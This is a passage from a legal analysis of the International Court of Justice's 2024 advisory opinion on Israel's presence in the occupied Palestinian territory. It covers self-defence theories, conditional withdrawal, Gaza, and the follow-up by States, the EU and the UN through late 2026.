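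He suggests using the purpose test only in exceptional cases, where a State has a plausible claim to self-defence but there is evidence of an especially serious ulterior purpose, such as conquest or the denial of self-determination. This would limit the damage to the *Nicaragua* rule, though the Court would still have to qualify what it said in 1986.

There may be an easier way to reconcile the two decisions: the Court could leave motives aside and ask whether the occupying power is using force that self-defence does not require. In the Nicaraguan case, if Nicaragua had really attacked El Salvador, the same operations would have helped to stop the attack, whatever the United States thought of the Nicaraguan government. Annexation is different because it changes what the force is used to do. Soldiers who hold a hillside so that settlers can live there are not repelling an attack, even if their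 government sincerely fears one.

Charlesworth raises that question, and Milanovic himself doubts that a purpose test is needed when her analysis of necessity seems to be enough for the Israeli case. The purpose test would change the outcome only where an occupation met every objective condition of self-defence but its government mainly wanted the land. Such cases are probably rare, because a government that wants land will usually take more of it, and stay longer, than its defence requires.

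### If Ukraine had annexed Kursk

The Kursk operation is a good test of all these theories because Ukraine's claim of self-defence was so strong. Some lawyers doubted that Ukraine controlled the area firmly enough to be occupying it while the fighting continued, but Ukraine appointed a military administration there in August 2024. If Ukraine had declared the land its own a few days later, in retaliation for Russia's annexations, the declaration would have had no legal effect, since self-defence gives no title to territory. But would Ukraine also have had to withdraw its troops while Russia was still attacking?

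| Approach | Would Ukraine have had to withdraw? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful from the start | No | Ukraine entered Kursk in self-defence |
| Self-defence irrelevant | Yes, if only the ban on annexation counts | Ukraine's defensive reasons would carry no weight |
| Necessity and proportionality | No, while holding the land helped to repel Russia | The need for the troops would not depend on the declaration |
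| Pretext | No | Russia's attack was real |
| Loss through abuse | Possibly at once; under the predominant-purpose test, only if keeping the land became the main aim | The answer depends on how much abuse is enough |
| Serious breach of a peremptory norm | Yes, on Milanovic's account | Annexation breaches a rule from which no State may depart |

The answers for Tladi and for Nolte and Cleveland are less certain than the table suggests. Two of Tladi's obstacles to self-defence would not arise in Kursk, because Russia is a State and was attacking from outside the occupied area. He also accepted that breaking certain rules does not always make a State's presence unlawful. He might therefore have accepted Ukraine's continued presence, which a rule that ignored self-defence altogether would not allow. Nolte and Cleveland's words, taken literally, suggest that Ukraine would have to withdraw, because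 a State that declares an annexation is using its army's presence to achieve one. But they were describing a comprehensive policy built up over decades, and they probably would not treat a single decree the same way.

The last row of the table gives the approach of the scholars Yaël Ronen and Ata Hindi. In Milanovic's summary, both hold that an occupation becomes illegal once the occupying power seriously breaches a peremptory norm, such as the ban on annexation or the right to self-determination. This approach is attractive because a court would not have to rank a government's purposes. But if Ukraine had announced that it was annexing Kursk, it would have had to leave immediately, even with Russian troops still advancing in the Donbas. Milanovic adds that self-defence may itself have peremptory status, so it is not obvious that the ban on annexation should prevail over it.

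This may be too strict a reading of Ronen, who requires the violation to be fundamental to the occupation. She could reply that Ukraine's presence in Kursk rested on Russia's attack, and that the annexation merely accompanied that presence. But she also counts open annexation among the clearest ways to reject the premises of occupation, so her test does not give a certain answer either. The Court did not adopt the approach in 2024. Judges Xue and Tladi gave peremptory norms a central place in their opinions, but even Tladi, who had led the UN International Law Commission's work on such norms, did not argue that their status alone made the occupation illegal.

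If Ukraine had annexed Kursk, the best answer is that it would have had to revoke the annexation but could have kept its troops there for as long as its defence required. Forcing it to withdraw would have helped the aggressor without protecting anyone's title, since Russia would have kept sovereignty over the region either way. Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu proposed the same remedy for Israel, so the example supports their objection as a general rule that annexation does not automatically make every soldier's presence unlawful.

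Ordering an end to annexation alone would suit Kursk, because Ukraine could have quickly revoked an annexation decree without moving its troops. In the West Bank, the annexation consists of settlements, roads, land records and courts, and much of the army's work is protecting them. Milanovic doubts that Israel could stop all of its unlawful policies and continue the occupation purely in self-defence, even if its leaders wanted to. He suspects that the eleven judges agreed more because of this practical difficulty than because of any shared theory, though he thinks a court could reasonably have ordered an end to the policies alone.

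Israel's withdrawal from Gaza in 2005 is some evidence against him, because Israel removed its settlers there but kept much of its control. This shows that an occupying power can separate settlement from military control, at least where the settlements are few. If Israel removed its settlers from the West Bank but kept military control, the case based on abuse would become much weaker. On Charlesworth's approach, Israel would still have to show that an armed attack was continuing and that it could not repel the attack without holding the whole territory.

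## May an occupying power stay until its security is assured?

Suppose Israel removed every settler from the West Bank and repealed its laws on East Jerusalem, but kept soldiers in the Jordan Valley because it feared an attack from the east. Could they stay until Israel had reliable guarantees of its safety? The three judges who found a "missing link" in the Court's reasoning thought security could justify such a presence. In the 2024 Opinion, the Court said Israel must leave and did not mention any guarantee that Israel must receive first.

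### The case for conditional withdrawal

Tomka and colleagues wrote that an occupying power must end an occupation as soon as its security no longer requires it. But they doubted that Israel could avoid substantial threats if it withdrew completely without any guarantee. Hamas, the armed Islamist movement that took control of Gaza after Israel's army left in 2005, denies that Israel has a right to exist and competes with the Palestinian Authority to lead Palestinians throughout the occupied territory. If Israel gave up the hills that overlook its coastal cities and Hamas then took power there, Israel would probably have to go to war to recover them.

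The three judges treated security as a right of both peoples. In their view, Israel must allow the Palestinians to exercise self-determination, and Palestine must at the same time offer Israel security guarantees. Until Israel has enough guarantees, the threats it faces could justify "a certain degree of control" over the territory. This is much less control than Israel exercises now, and all three judges voted for the clause that obliges it to evacuate its settlers. Their argument could therefore justify, at most, security measures such as a radar station or soldiers at a border crossing, but not Israeli civilian settlements.

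In *From Illegal Annexation to Illegal Occupation* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the Israeli legal scholar Ariel Zemach writes that an occupying power may have a legitimate interest in preventing attacks and an illegitimate one in keeping the land. If the occupation itself is illegal, he argues, the legitimate interest no longer counts, and the State must withdraw "regardless of grave risks to its national security". He would instead require Israel to stop annexing land, remove the settlements and negotiate its withdrawal in good faith.

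Shany and Cohen reach a similar conclusion in *Security Considerations, the Duty to End Belligerent Occupations* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). They favour a broad reading of self-defence, under which a State may use force until it has removed threats that it can reasonably foresee. They cite the Allies' insistence on unconditional surrender in the Second World War as one example, though it is better evidence of how far a State may pursue a war than of how long its army may stay afterwards. They also argue that many of Israel's allies will hesitate to call for a full withdrawal if the Court has not tried to protect Israel's security.

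Vice-President Julia Sebutinde went much further in her dissent, arguing that the Court should have refused to give an opinion because it lacked balanced information and risked undermining the agreed framework for negotiations. She also relied on the principle of *uti possidetis juris*, under which a new State normally inherits the administrative boundaries of the territory it emerges from. If the principle applied to the British Mandate for Palestine, Israel could claim title to the West Bank and Gaza dating from 1948.

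That claim would make a security condition unnecessary, since a State needs no special reason to keep soldiers on its own land. But it is hard to reconcile with agreements that Israel has signed. In the first Oslo accord, in 1993, Israel agreed to settle its borders with the Palestinians through negotiation. Its 1994 peace treaty with Jordan set only an "administrative" boundary between Jordan and the land that Israel's military government had controlled since 1967.

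### What resolution 242 requires

The Security Council adopted resolution 242 unanimously in November 1967, five months after the Six-Day War. It sets out two principles for a lasting peace: Israel's forces should withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", and every State in the area should be able to live in peace "within secure and recognized boundaries". Diplomats call this exchange "land for peace".

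Lawyers have long disagreed about whether Resolution 242 requires Israel to withdraw from all the territories or only some, because the French text has a definite article before "territories" and the English text does not. The resolution also lists the principles of withdrawal and peace together and does not set an order between them.

Tomka and colleagues read the resolution as linking the two. Boundaries become "recognized" when the parties agree on them, and they are "secure" only if both States are safe behind them. The judges found the same link in later resolutions:

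- Resolution 338 of 1973 called for negotiations to start at the same time as the ceasefire in that year's war.
- Resolution 1515 of 2003 endorsed the Roadmap, a plan for two States drawn up by the United States, the European Union, Russia and the United Nations.
- Resolution 2334 of 2016 urged a peace based on several agreed terms, including the principle of land for peace.
- Resolution 2735, adopted less than six weeks before the 2024 Opinion, restated the Council's commitment to two democratic States living side by side.

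The judges concluded that the principles repeated in these resolutions are binding, although the Council's power to create binding duties is clearest under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers enforcement. They relied on the Namibia opinion, where the Court said that deciding whether a resolution is binding requires analysing its language. They also noted that in the 2004 Wall Opinion the Court described good-faith implementation of the Council's resolutions, especially 242 and 338, as the only way to end the situation. Even the General Assembly called for negotiations on a peace agreement in the resolution that requested the 2024 Opinion.

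All this is good evidence that the United Nations expects Israel to withdraw as part of a peace settlement, but weaker evidence that Israel may stay until there is one. The Security Council "urges" diplomatic efforts in resolution 2334 and reaffirms a "vision" in resolution 2735, and neither word is a natural way to authorise a State to hold foreign territory. In resolution 476 of 1980, the Council also stressed the need to end the "prolonged occupation".

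The history of resolution 242 also weakens the argument. The Council was addressing a war between States, and it referred to the Palestinians only indirectly, through "the refugee problem". Egypt and Jordan later made peace with Israel, but the Israeli army remained in the West Bank. The three judges reply that "every State in the area" includes a future Palestinian State. This reading protects Palestinians' security as well as Israel's, but it also makes Israel's withdrawal depend partly on guarantees from a State that cannot fully function while the occupation continues.

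The International Court of Justice treated secure borders as a goal rather than a condition for withdrawal. Near the end of the 2024 Opinion, it wrote that a Palestinian State living beside Israel within secure and recognised borders would contribute to the security of the whole region.

### Did the Oslo Accords allow Israel to stay?

The Oslo Accords contain clearer promises about security than the Council's resolutions do. In the first accord, the Palestine Liberation Organization agreed that Israel would continue to defend the territory against external threats and remain responsible for the overall security of Israelis there. The second accord gives Israel "the overriding responsibility for security" in order to protect Israelis and confront terrorism. The parties left Jerusalem, refugees, settlements, security arrangements and borders to later negotiations.

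Judge Tomka and his colleagues complained that the Court had treated the Oslo Accords as almost irrelevant, although the accords are still in force and govern much of daily life in the territory. They counted 34 of the 59 participants as supporters of a negotiated two-State solution. In their view, Israel and the Palestinians had agreed on how the occupation should end, and the Court should have said that both must resume direct talks without delay.

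In the Oslo Accords, the Palestinians agreed to divide certain powers with an army that was already there, for an interim period meant to last no more than five years. They did not consent to the occupation. If they had freely invited the army to stay, its presence would not be an occupation.

The International Court of Justice held that the Oslo Accords do not allow Israel to annex occupied territory or stay there permanently, and do not reduce its obligations. It relied on Article 47 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which prevents local leaders, who negotiate from a weak position, from signing away the residents' protection. It also noted that the Palestinians' "legitimate rights", which the accords recognise, include self-determination.

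The three judges conceded that the accords cannot override humanitarian law or human rights law, and that Israel cannot claim its rights under the accords if it does not meet its obligations under them. They also found that Israel's post-1995 settlements breach the second accord, so by their own reasoning Israel has a weak claim to rely on the accords' security clauses. Their case for conditional withdrawal therefore has to rest mainly on the Council's resolutions and on the threats themselves.

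### A condition without an end date

The Court ruled that security concerns cannot override the ban on acquiring territory by force. This fully answers a government that annexes a valley for its security, but only partly answers one that keeps soldiers there without claiming title. The Court went further by refusing to let an occupying power attach conditions to the Palestinian people's right to self-determination. Judge Xue Hanqin added that Israel could not guarantee its security through "unilateral and destructive policies" against the Palestinians.

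Conditional withdrawal also has a practical problem, because an occupying power can help keep the condition unmet. It usually assesses for itself the threats it faces, and it can refuse to negotiate the guarantees that would remove them. Yusuf suspected that Israel's conduct in the territory was prolonging the conflict. A government that wanted to keep the land could therefore stay indefinitely without claiming that its presence was permanent.

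Supporters of the condition answer this with a duty to negotiate. The three judges would require both sides to return to negotiations immediately. Zemach argues that refusing to negotiate in good faith is part of the unlawful policy of annexation, so Israel must end that refusal. These duties make the condition fairer, but neither the judges nor Zemach explains what should happen if Israel breaches them for another twenty years. Under the joint opinion's reasoning, Israel would be violating its duty to negotiate, but its soldiers could lawfully stay as long as the threats were serious.

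Zemach concedes that if an occupying power could clearly get the security it needed through talks but refused to hold them, a duty to negotiate would be no different from a duty to withdraw. He denies that Israel is in this position, given the threats it faces and the guarantees it could reasonably demand. He may be right, but it is hard to know what guarantees are available before anyone has seriously negotiated them.

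The condition could also let armed groups veto an end to the occupation. A faction that opposed any peace with Israel could prolong the occupation by firing rockets every few years, even if most Palestinians wanted an agreement. The three judges wrote that neither side alone was to blame for the failure of past negotiations, which is a good reason not to make the end of the occupation depend on either side's cooperation.

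A duty to leave without any guarantee is also dangerous, because it gives Palestinian leaders less reason to offer guarantees and a hasty withdrawal could leave nobody able to stop attacks. The best way to meet both concerns would be for an outside body, such as the Security Council, to decide which guarantees were necessary and set a timetable. An occupying power could then ask for monitors or a demilitarised zone, but it could not decide alone that the territory was still too dangerous to leave.

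### What "as rapidly as possible" leaves open

The Court's wording on timing leaves some room for such an arrangement. In *‘As Rapidly as Possible’*, Levin (2024) asks why the majority chose that ambiguous phrase when a State should ordinarily stop an illegal act immediately. The choice seems deliberate, because the Court used "immediately" for Israel's duty to stop new settlement activity. It had earlier told South Africa to leave Namibia immediately, but told Britain to end its administration of the Chagos Archipelago "as rapidly as possible".

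Nolte and Cleveland explained in their joint declaration that "significant practical issues" made an immediate withdrawal impossible. They did not list these issues, but an army that has governed a territory for decades has prisons, border crossings and a population registry to hand over. Shany and Cohen suggest that the issues could include pressing security concerns, though they think the Court left Israel little latitude.

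Judge Yuji Iwasawa, who voted with the majority, gave security a clearer role. In his separate opinion, Iwasawa (2024) accepted that Israel's presence is unlawful and must end. But because Israel has legitimate security concerns, he wrote, it does not have to withdraw all its forces "immediately and unconditionally". He thought the details of the withdrawal should follow from arrangements based on land for peace and the two-State solution, supervised by the General Assembly and the Security Council.

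In the first months, Iwasawa's approach and the joint opinion might lead to much the same troop movements. If negotiations collapsed, Israel's soldiers could lawfully stay where they were under the joint opinion while serious threats remained. For Iwasawa, even then their presence would be a continuing wrong that Israel had to end. The United Nations might then look for another arrangement, such as an international force in the Jordan Valley, but Iwasawa did not say whether Israel would have to agree to it. If Israel's consent were required, his approach could give it the same power to delay withdrawal as the joint opinion does.

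In the 2024 Opinion, the Court also did not say whether soldiers should stay until the last settler has left, or who should police the land afterwards. It left the "precise modalities" of the withdrawal, meaning the practical arrangements, to the General Assembly and the Security Council. Some soldiers would probably have to stay for a while to carry out the evacuation.

The most defensible reading is that Israel may take the time an orderly withdrawal requires and seek guarantees while it withdraws, but may not stop withdrawing because it has not received them. This fits the Court's refusal to let an occupying power attach conditions to self-determination. The Chagos opinion also supports this reading, since the Court used the same phrase, "as rapidly as possible", without making Britain's departure depend on security guarantees. But the Court did not spell this out, and a government wanting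 to delay could argue that withdrawal was not yet "possible" because it was not yet safe.

### The dispute over Gaza

Gaza is the hardest case for the Court's conclusion. Iwasawa explains that the Court took a "functional approach" to Gaza after Israel's 2005 withdrawal, tying Israel's duties to the control it kept without deciding whether Gaza was still occupied in the full legal sense. Yet the Court also found that Israel's continued presence "as an occupying Power" was unlawful throughout the Palestinian territory, including Gaza. It is hard to see how that conclusion can apply to Gaza before October 2023 unless Gaza was occupied then.

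Tomka and colleagues objected that the Court had inferred the illegality of Israel's presence from settlement and annexation, although Israel had dismantled its settlements in Gaza and the Court cited no evidence of a plan to annex it. They called this an "incomprehensible discrepancy" between cause and consequence. Hamas had attacked Israel from Gaza well before 7 October 2023, and they thought the Court lacked the evidence to decide how far security justified Israel's controls after 2005. In their view, the Court should have confined its findings to the West Bank, including East Jerusalem.

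Cleveland, who voted with the majority, shared this objection with judges who thought that Israel could stay. She thought that the Court should have examined the long-standing situation in Gaza and identified Israel's legal obligations there. The argument she made jointly with Nolte, that an occupying power loses its security justification through annexation, does not clearly extend to Gaza without evidence of annexation there.

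The Court's justification, in paragraph 262, was the unity of the Palestinian territory. That unity has strong support, since Israel accepted it in the second Oslo accord and the Security Council called Gaza "an integral part" of the territory occupied in 1967. Judge Iwasawa agreed with the Court on this basis, although he recognised that Israel had sought sovereignty only over East Jerusalem and large parts of the West Bank.

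The unity of the territory shows who is entitled to Gaza, but not that every Israeli control there is unlawful. If Israel's navy searches a Gaza-bound ship for rockets, the search may be defensive even though Gaza and the West Bank belong to the same people. The Court's findings on how travel restrictions and dependence on Israel impeded self-determination were better evidence of unlawfulness. Stopping a student from moving from Gaza to a university in the West Bank affects Palestinian self-determination much more directly than searching a ship for weapons does. To make the case properly, the Court would have had to distinguish the controls that security required from those it did not.

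Both sides can also cite Gaza as evidence. Shany and Cohen write that many Israelis saw the attack of 7 October 2023 as a direct result of leaving Gaza in 2005 without security arrangements. This is a serious reason to plan guarantees alongside a withdrawal. But Israel left without negotiating a handover, and it still controlled the airspace, the coast and most of the crossings when the attack came. The attack is therefore stronger evidence that withdrawing without arrangements is dangerous than that continued control keeps Israel safe.

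The renewed fighting made the Court's wording harder to apply. In September 2023, ending Israel's presence in Gaza would mostly have meant giving up its control over movement, the coast and the population registry. By July 2024, it also meant withdrawing an army that was fighting there. Because of the hostilities, Iwasawa singled out Gaza as a place that Israel did not have to leave immediately and unconditionally. The Court included Gaza in Israel's duty to withdraw but did not assess the military response to the October 2023 attack, so it did not decide whether that response gave Israel a separate legal basis for having troops there.

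## What must Israel, other States and the United Nations do, and what have they done?

The International Court of Justice found that Israel's presence in the Palestinian territory is a continuing wrongful act, so Israel must end it and repair the damage. The Court found that other States and the United Nations also have duties, because the rules Israel broke protect interests that all States share.

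### What Israel owes

Besides withdrawing and ending settlement building, Israel must repeal every law and measure that creates or maintains the unlawful situation, including those that discriminate against Palestinians or aim to change the make-up of the population. It must also make full reparation, which should, as far as possible, undo all the consequences of the wrong and restore the situation that would probably have existed without it. The Court took this standard from a 1928 judgment about a factory at Chorzów, in Poland.

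Israel must return the land and other property it has seized since 1967, along with cultural objects and archives it took from Palestinian institutions. It must dismantle the parts of the wall that stand in the occupied territory, evacuate the settlers, and let Palestinians displaced during the occupation return to their "original place of residence". This last duty applies only to displacement since 1967, so it does not cover a family that fled from Haifa to Lebanon in 1948. It is less clear where a family could return if it fled from Haifa to a camp near Jericho in 1948, then to Jordan in 1967. The Court probably meant the camp, but a lawyer for the family could argue that its original place of residence was Haifa.

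Where restitution is materially impossible, Israel owes compensation. For example, it cannot return a house it demolished in 1985, but it can pay the owner. Moving hundreds of thousands of settlers would be difficult and expensive, but not materially impossible. The Court also listed evacuating the settlers as a separate duty in its final answer, so Israel cannot keep the settlements by paying for the land.

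The Court did not name a sum or a body to hear claims. After the Wall Opinion, the General Assembly set up a register of the damage caused by the wall, but the register only records claims and has no money to pay them.

### Recognition and assistance

Other States' two main duties are not to recognise the situation as legal and not to help maintain it. A government would breach the first duty by signing a treaty with Israel that covered farms in the Jordan Valley as if the valley were Israeli. It would breach the second by lending Israel money for a settlement road, even if it declared the settlement illegal.

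The Court said that States must not make treaties in which Israel purports to act for the occupied territory, and that their embassies in Israel must do nothing that recognises its presence in that territory. They must also avoid economic dealings that may entrench that presence, and "take steps to prevent" trade and investment that help to maintain the situation. The duty to prevent trade goes furthest, because it requires governments to restrain private companies as well as themselves.

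States must distinguish between Israel and the occupied territory in their dealings, but they need not break off relations with Israel. A State may, for example, buy software from Tel Aviv while refusing wine from a settlement near Hebron. It may also accept changes to the 1967 lines if Israel and the Palestinians agree on them.

The Security Council had already called on States to make this distinction in resolution 2334 of 2016. The Court noted that call and similar ones by the General Assembly, and said that States were "under an obligation". That step is rather quick, since a call is not an order. But the duties have a firmer basis in the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on State responsibility, which set out the same two duties for any serious breach of a peremptory norm. The Court added that States must cooperate with the United Nations to end the unlawful presence, and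 that parties to the Fourth Geneva Convention must ensure that Israel complies with humanitarian law. It did not say how much effort either duty requires.

### What non-assistance means for a box of dates

If customs officers in Dublin admit dates from a settlement in the Jordan Valley at the reduced tariff that the European Union gives Israeli produce, they are treating the valley as part of Israel. The EU has long tried to avoid this by refusing settlement goods the lower tariff and requiring labels that show their origin. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said in July 2026 that this policy had done little to curb the trade because member States applied it inconsistently (Pala, 2026, *EU's Kallas says most member states support curbing trade*).

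Accurate labels would deal only with recognition. A customer who buys correctly labelled dates still pays the grower, and the income helps the settlement survive. The small size of a single purchase would be a poor defence for an importer, because every importer could use it and their combined purchases would still sustain the settlement.

The Court did not explicitly say that States must ban settlement goods. A government might comply by setting a tariff high enough to stop the trade, though a ban is the simplest way to stop it. Slovenia and Spain restricted the trade in 2025, and by May 2026 the Netherlands, Belgium and Ireland were working on their own laws, according to The National's *EU 'not fast enough' as Dutch go it alone on Israeli settlements* (2026).

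Ireland's parliament passed a bill on 15 July 2026 to ban imports of goods from Israeli settlements. The foreign minister lists the settlements' postal codes, and importing goods from those codes becomes a customs offence, so officers can search for and seize the goods (IrishCentral, *Ireland's ban on goods from Israeli settlements to become law*, 2026). The minister, Helen McEntee, said the bill would help Ireland comply with the obligations the Court identified in 2024 (IrishCentral, *Irish Government approves text of bill to prohibit import of goods*, 2026).

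Ireland has imported little from Israeli settlements. It bought about €200,000 worth of goods from them in 2024, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Ireland advances ban on imported goods from Israeli settlements* (2026). From 2020 to 2024 the total was under €1 million, mostly for fruit, vegetables and timber, according to AFP figures in ARY News' *Ireland passes bill banning goods from Israeli settlements* (2026).

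Services are worth more than goods, but a last attempt to include them in the bill failed, as The Irish Times' *Occupied Territories Bill set to be signed into law within weeks* (2026) reports. The Court referred to trade and investment without limiting either to goods. A booking website in Dublin that takes a commission on a holiday flat in a settlement helps the settlement at least as much as the shop does. Micheál Martin, the prime minister, called a ban on services "not implementable" and feared that it would hurt American companies in Ireland, because some US States penalise firms that take part in boycotts of Israel. Senator Frances Black, who introduced the first version of the bill in 2018, said that the government's version did not meet Ireland's legal obligations. Her reading of the Court's words is the better one, although a duty to "take steps" gives a government some room to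 start with goods, which are easier to ban. A second bill, covering services, was due in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *New Occupied Territories Bill including trade in services to be introduced* (2026).

A ban by the whole EU would matter more. Trade policy belongs to the EU, so a member State that acts alone has to rely on an exception, such as public policy. In July 2026 the European Commission gave foreign ministers a choice of an import licensing system, prohibitive tariffs or a ban. Kallas said a ban had the most support, but diplomats told reporters that no option had a clear majority, according to Dawn's *EU divided over curbing trade with Israeli settlements*.

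The EU institutions also disagreed about how many votes a ban would need. The Commission and some governments thought that it required unanimity. The Council's lawyers thought that 15 of the 27 States would be enough if they represented 65 per cent of the EU's population. The voting rule could decide whether a ban passed, because a single State can block a measure that requires unanimity. The EU was able to impose new sanctions on violent settlers in May only because a change of government in Hungary had ended that country's veto.

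The Commission had also proposed in 2025 to suspend the EU's free trade arrangements with Israel as a whole, but too few governments agreed, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *EU seeks to advance trade ban on Israeli settlements* (2026). The EU took 29.4 per cent of Israel's exports in 2025, so suspension would have put far more pressure on Israel than a ban on settlement goods such as dates. But it would have gone beyond the duty not to assist, because most of that trade does not involve the settlements.

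### The General Assembly's deadline

On 18 September 2024, the General Assembly demanded that Israel end its unlawful presence within twelve months, setting a deadline for what the Court had said must happen "as rapidly as possible". The United Nations recorded 124 votes in favour, 14 against and 43 abstentions. Arab News' *UN demands Israel end ‘unlawful’ presence in Palestinian territories within 12 months* (2024) reports that Israel and the United States voted against.

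States that abstained did not necessarily disagree with the Court's findings. Switzerland's delegate said the occupation was undoubtedly illegal, but abstained because the timetable ignored Israel's security concerns. Australia also abstained, complaining that the Assembly was asking States to go beyond the opinion. New Zealand voted in favour but called the deadline "frankly unrealistic", and Singapore did so despite its reservations about using advisory opinions to avoid the need for a State's consent. The United Nations' summary of the debate, *Diverging on How Best to Resolve Crisis* (2024), also records a more basic objection from Papua New Guinea, which voted against because the text demanded concessions from Israel alone.

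The Assembly can only recommend action, and it set a deadline without a plan for who would take over the border crossings, prisons and policing. Israel had rejected the opinion on the day the Court delivered it, when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that the Jewish people could not be occupiers in their own land. When the deadline passed on 18 September 2025, Israel had not withdrawn from any of the occupied territory. Its army was advancing into Gaza City, and Israel had just approved the E1 settlement plan in the West Bank.

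A shorter list of first steps with deadlines, such as ending settlement subsidies within three months, might have been harder for Israel's allies to dismiss. It would also have shown within weeks whether Israel meant to comply.

### Weapons and recognition

The Assembly also asked States to move towards ending imports from settlements, and to stop supplying arms where there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" that Israel may use them in the occupied territory, according to Dawn's *UNGA demands Israel end ‘unlawful’ presence in Palestinian territories within 12 months* (2024). The Court had not mentioned arms. Including them is sensible for rifles that soldiers will carry on patrol around settlements, but makes little sense for interceptors that shoot down missiles over Tel Aviv. Weapons that can be used for both occupation and defence, such as fighter aircraft, are harder to judge.

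In June 2025 the High Court in London refused to stop Britain supplying parts for the F-35 fighter to a shared pool from which Israel can draw, because the judges thought the decision belonged to the government and parliament. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court told the Dutch government to reconsider its export licence for F-35 parts, and kept the exports suspended in the meantime. Both cases mainly concerned the risk that Israel would violate humanitarian law in Gaza, so opponents of arms sales could have brought them without the 2024 Opinion. That risk was also the main reason Britain suspended about 30 of its 350 arms export licences for Israel in September 2024. Slovenia and Spain went further in 2025 and adopted arms embargoes.

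Recognising Palestine as a State is separate from the duty not to recognise Israel's presence as lawful. The Court said that the Palestinian people has a right to a State, but did not tell other governments to recognise one. Ireland, Norway, Spain and Slovenia had recognised Palestine shortly before the opinion. Britain, Canada and Australia, which had all abstained in the Assembly in 2024, followed on 21 September 2025, three days after the Assembly's deadline expired, and France did so the next day. These decisions changed nothing in the occupied territory, but they make it harder for those governments to accept Israel's description of the West Bank as "disputed" land.

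### The position of the United States

At the hearings in February 2024, the United States asked the judges not to find that Israel must withdraw immediately and unconditionally. After the opinion, the State Department repeated that Israel's support for settlements was inconsistent with international law, but said that the breadth of the Court's findings would complicate efforts to end the conflict. The next administration was more tolerant of the settlements. President Donald Trump cancelled American sanctions on violent settlers on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

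The United States has also discouraged others from acting. It warned that the Irish bill could harm American businesses in Ireland, according to Israel National News' *Ireland passes bill banning imports from Israeli communities in Judea and Samaria*. Yet Trump said in September 2025 that he would not allow Israel to annex the West Bank. His statement has probably done more than the Court's opinion to keep Israel from declaring annexation, although it did not stop de facto annexation.

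### The October 2025 opinion

In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the Court a narrower question, about Israel's obligations to the United Nations, aid organisations and other States working in the occupied territory. The Knesset had passed laws to stop UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, from operating in what Israel regards as its territory, and to bar Israeli officials from dealing with the agency.

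The Court answered on 22 October 2025. Its earlier opinion had tied Israel's duties in Gaza to its degree of control there, and the Court now found that this control had increased greatly since October 2023 and that Israel's duties had grown with it. The Court also spelled out some of the duties that an unlawful occupier keeps until it leaves. Israel must ensure that residents have food, water, shelter and medical care. As long as they are short of these, it must agree to relief schemes and help them work, including those of UNRWA. The Court accepted that Israel has security concerns, but said that they do not create a general exception to humanitarian law.

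A year later, the UN and Israel still disagreed about the facts. Tom Fletcher, the UN's humanitarian chief, told the Security Council in November 2026 that 1.4 million people in Gaza faced crisis levels of hunger or worse and that medical supplies waited a median of 74 days for clearance, according to Noroeste's *Israel da luz verde a una fuerza internacional en Gaza*. JNS's *Board of Peace rep praises latest Gaza developments* reports that Danny Danon, Israel's ambassador, denied that supplies were short and blamed Fletcher's agency for failing to deliver about 60,000 tents waiting at the border. Danon may be right about the tents, but a backlog at the border would not explain the long wait for medical supplies to be cleared.

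### Resolution 2803 and the Board of Peace

The Security Council dealt with Gaza separately. On 17 November 2025, five weeks after a ceasefire began, it voted 13 to 0, with Russia and China abstaining, to adopt a resolution drafted by the United States. *Resolution 2803 (2025)* welcomed both Trump's plan to end the war and the creation of a Board of Peace, chaired by Trump, to act as a transitional administration. It also authorised an International Stabilization Force to secure the territory and oversee its demilitarisation. Palestinian technocrats would run daily services under the Board.

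The Board and the force have authority until 31 December 2027, unless the Council decides otherwise, and the Board must report every six months. Israel's withdrawal has no date. Its army is to leave according to "standards, milestones and timeframes linked to demilitarization", which several parties, including Israel, must agree on. Even then, it may keep a security perimeter inside Gaza "until Gaza is properly secure from any resurgent terror threat", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza* (2025).

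The first year produced some gains. Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's high representative for Gaza, told the Council on 30 November 2026 that Hamas had returned all the hostages, major military operations had wound down and more aid had come in. But he also said that Israel was still carrying out daily strikes and that Hamas had not ended its military activity, according to Arab News' *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to*. Gaza's health ministry counted 1,679 Palestinians killed since the ceasefire.

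Israel and Hamas had been stuck for months over who should move first. Under the ceasefire, Israel had pulled back to the Yellow Line, which left it holding about 53 per cent of Gaza. By August 2026 it held more than 60 per cent. Hamas had just accepted a road map for giving up its weapons, but its negotiator said it would take no step until Israel returned to the Yellow Line, according to The American Conservative's *The Board of Peace’s New Gaza Deal Faces Major Hurdles*. Netanyahu replied that Israel would not leave its current positions until Hamas was "completely disarmed", according to i24NEWS's *Netanyahu rejects Board of Peace's plan for IDF to withdraw*.

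The Board then sided largely with Israel. It said Hamas must finish giving up its weapons before Israel withdraws beyond the Yellow Line, as The Media Line's *Board of Peace Backs Hamas Disarmament-First Gaza Framework* reports. This left open whether Israel first had to pull back to the line, the step Hamas was waiting for.

On 29 November 2026, more than a year after the Council authorised the stabilisation force, Israel agreed to let in a first contingent. Several hundred Moroccan soldiers were to deploy in the ruins of Rafah, in the south. Israel did not approve the entry of the new police force or of the technocrats meant to replace Hamas, according to The Times of Israel's *Top Board of Peace envoy* (2026). Israel also ruled out any reconstruction before Hamas disarms, according to JNS's *Board of Peace briefs Trump on latest Gaza developments, Kushner says* (2026).

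Israel's demand is understandable, because Hamas started the war and could start another. But Hamas is unlikely to hand its weapons to a police force that Israel keeps out. In its November report, the Board called on Israel to approve the police without delay and warned that neither party could treat the other's delay "as license for its own inaction", according to ETV Bharat's *Board Of Peace Delivers Bleak Report On Gaza, Warning Of Ceasefire Collapse* (2026). Even Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, told his "friends and colleagues in Israel" that they had to let the new bodies do their work, according to ETV Bharat's *Board Of Peace Officials Brief Trump And UN On Gaza Developments* (2026).

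### Is the resolution consistent with the 2024 Opinion?

The Security Council did not mention the opinion in resolution 2803. Francesca Albanese, an international lawyer and the UN special rapporteur on the territory, said within days that the resolution violated the Palestinians' right to self-determination and the UN Charter. *UN Security Council Resolution 2803 and the Comprehensive Plan*, an analysis by the Israeli think tank JCFA, is less critical but calls the framework "legally and operationally ambiguous".

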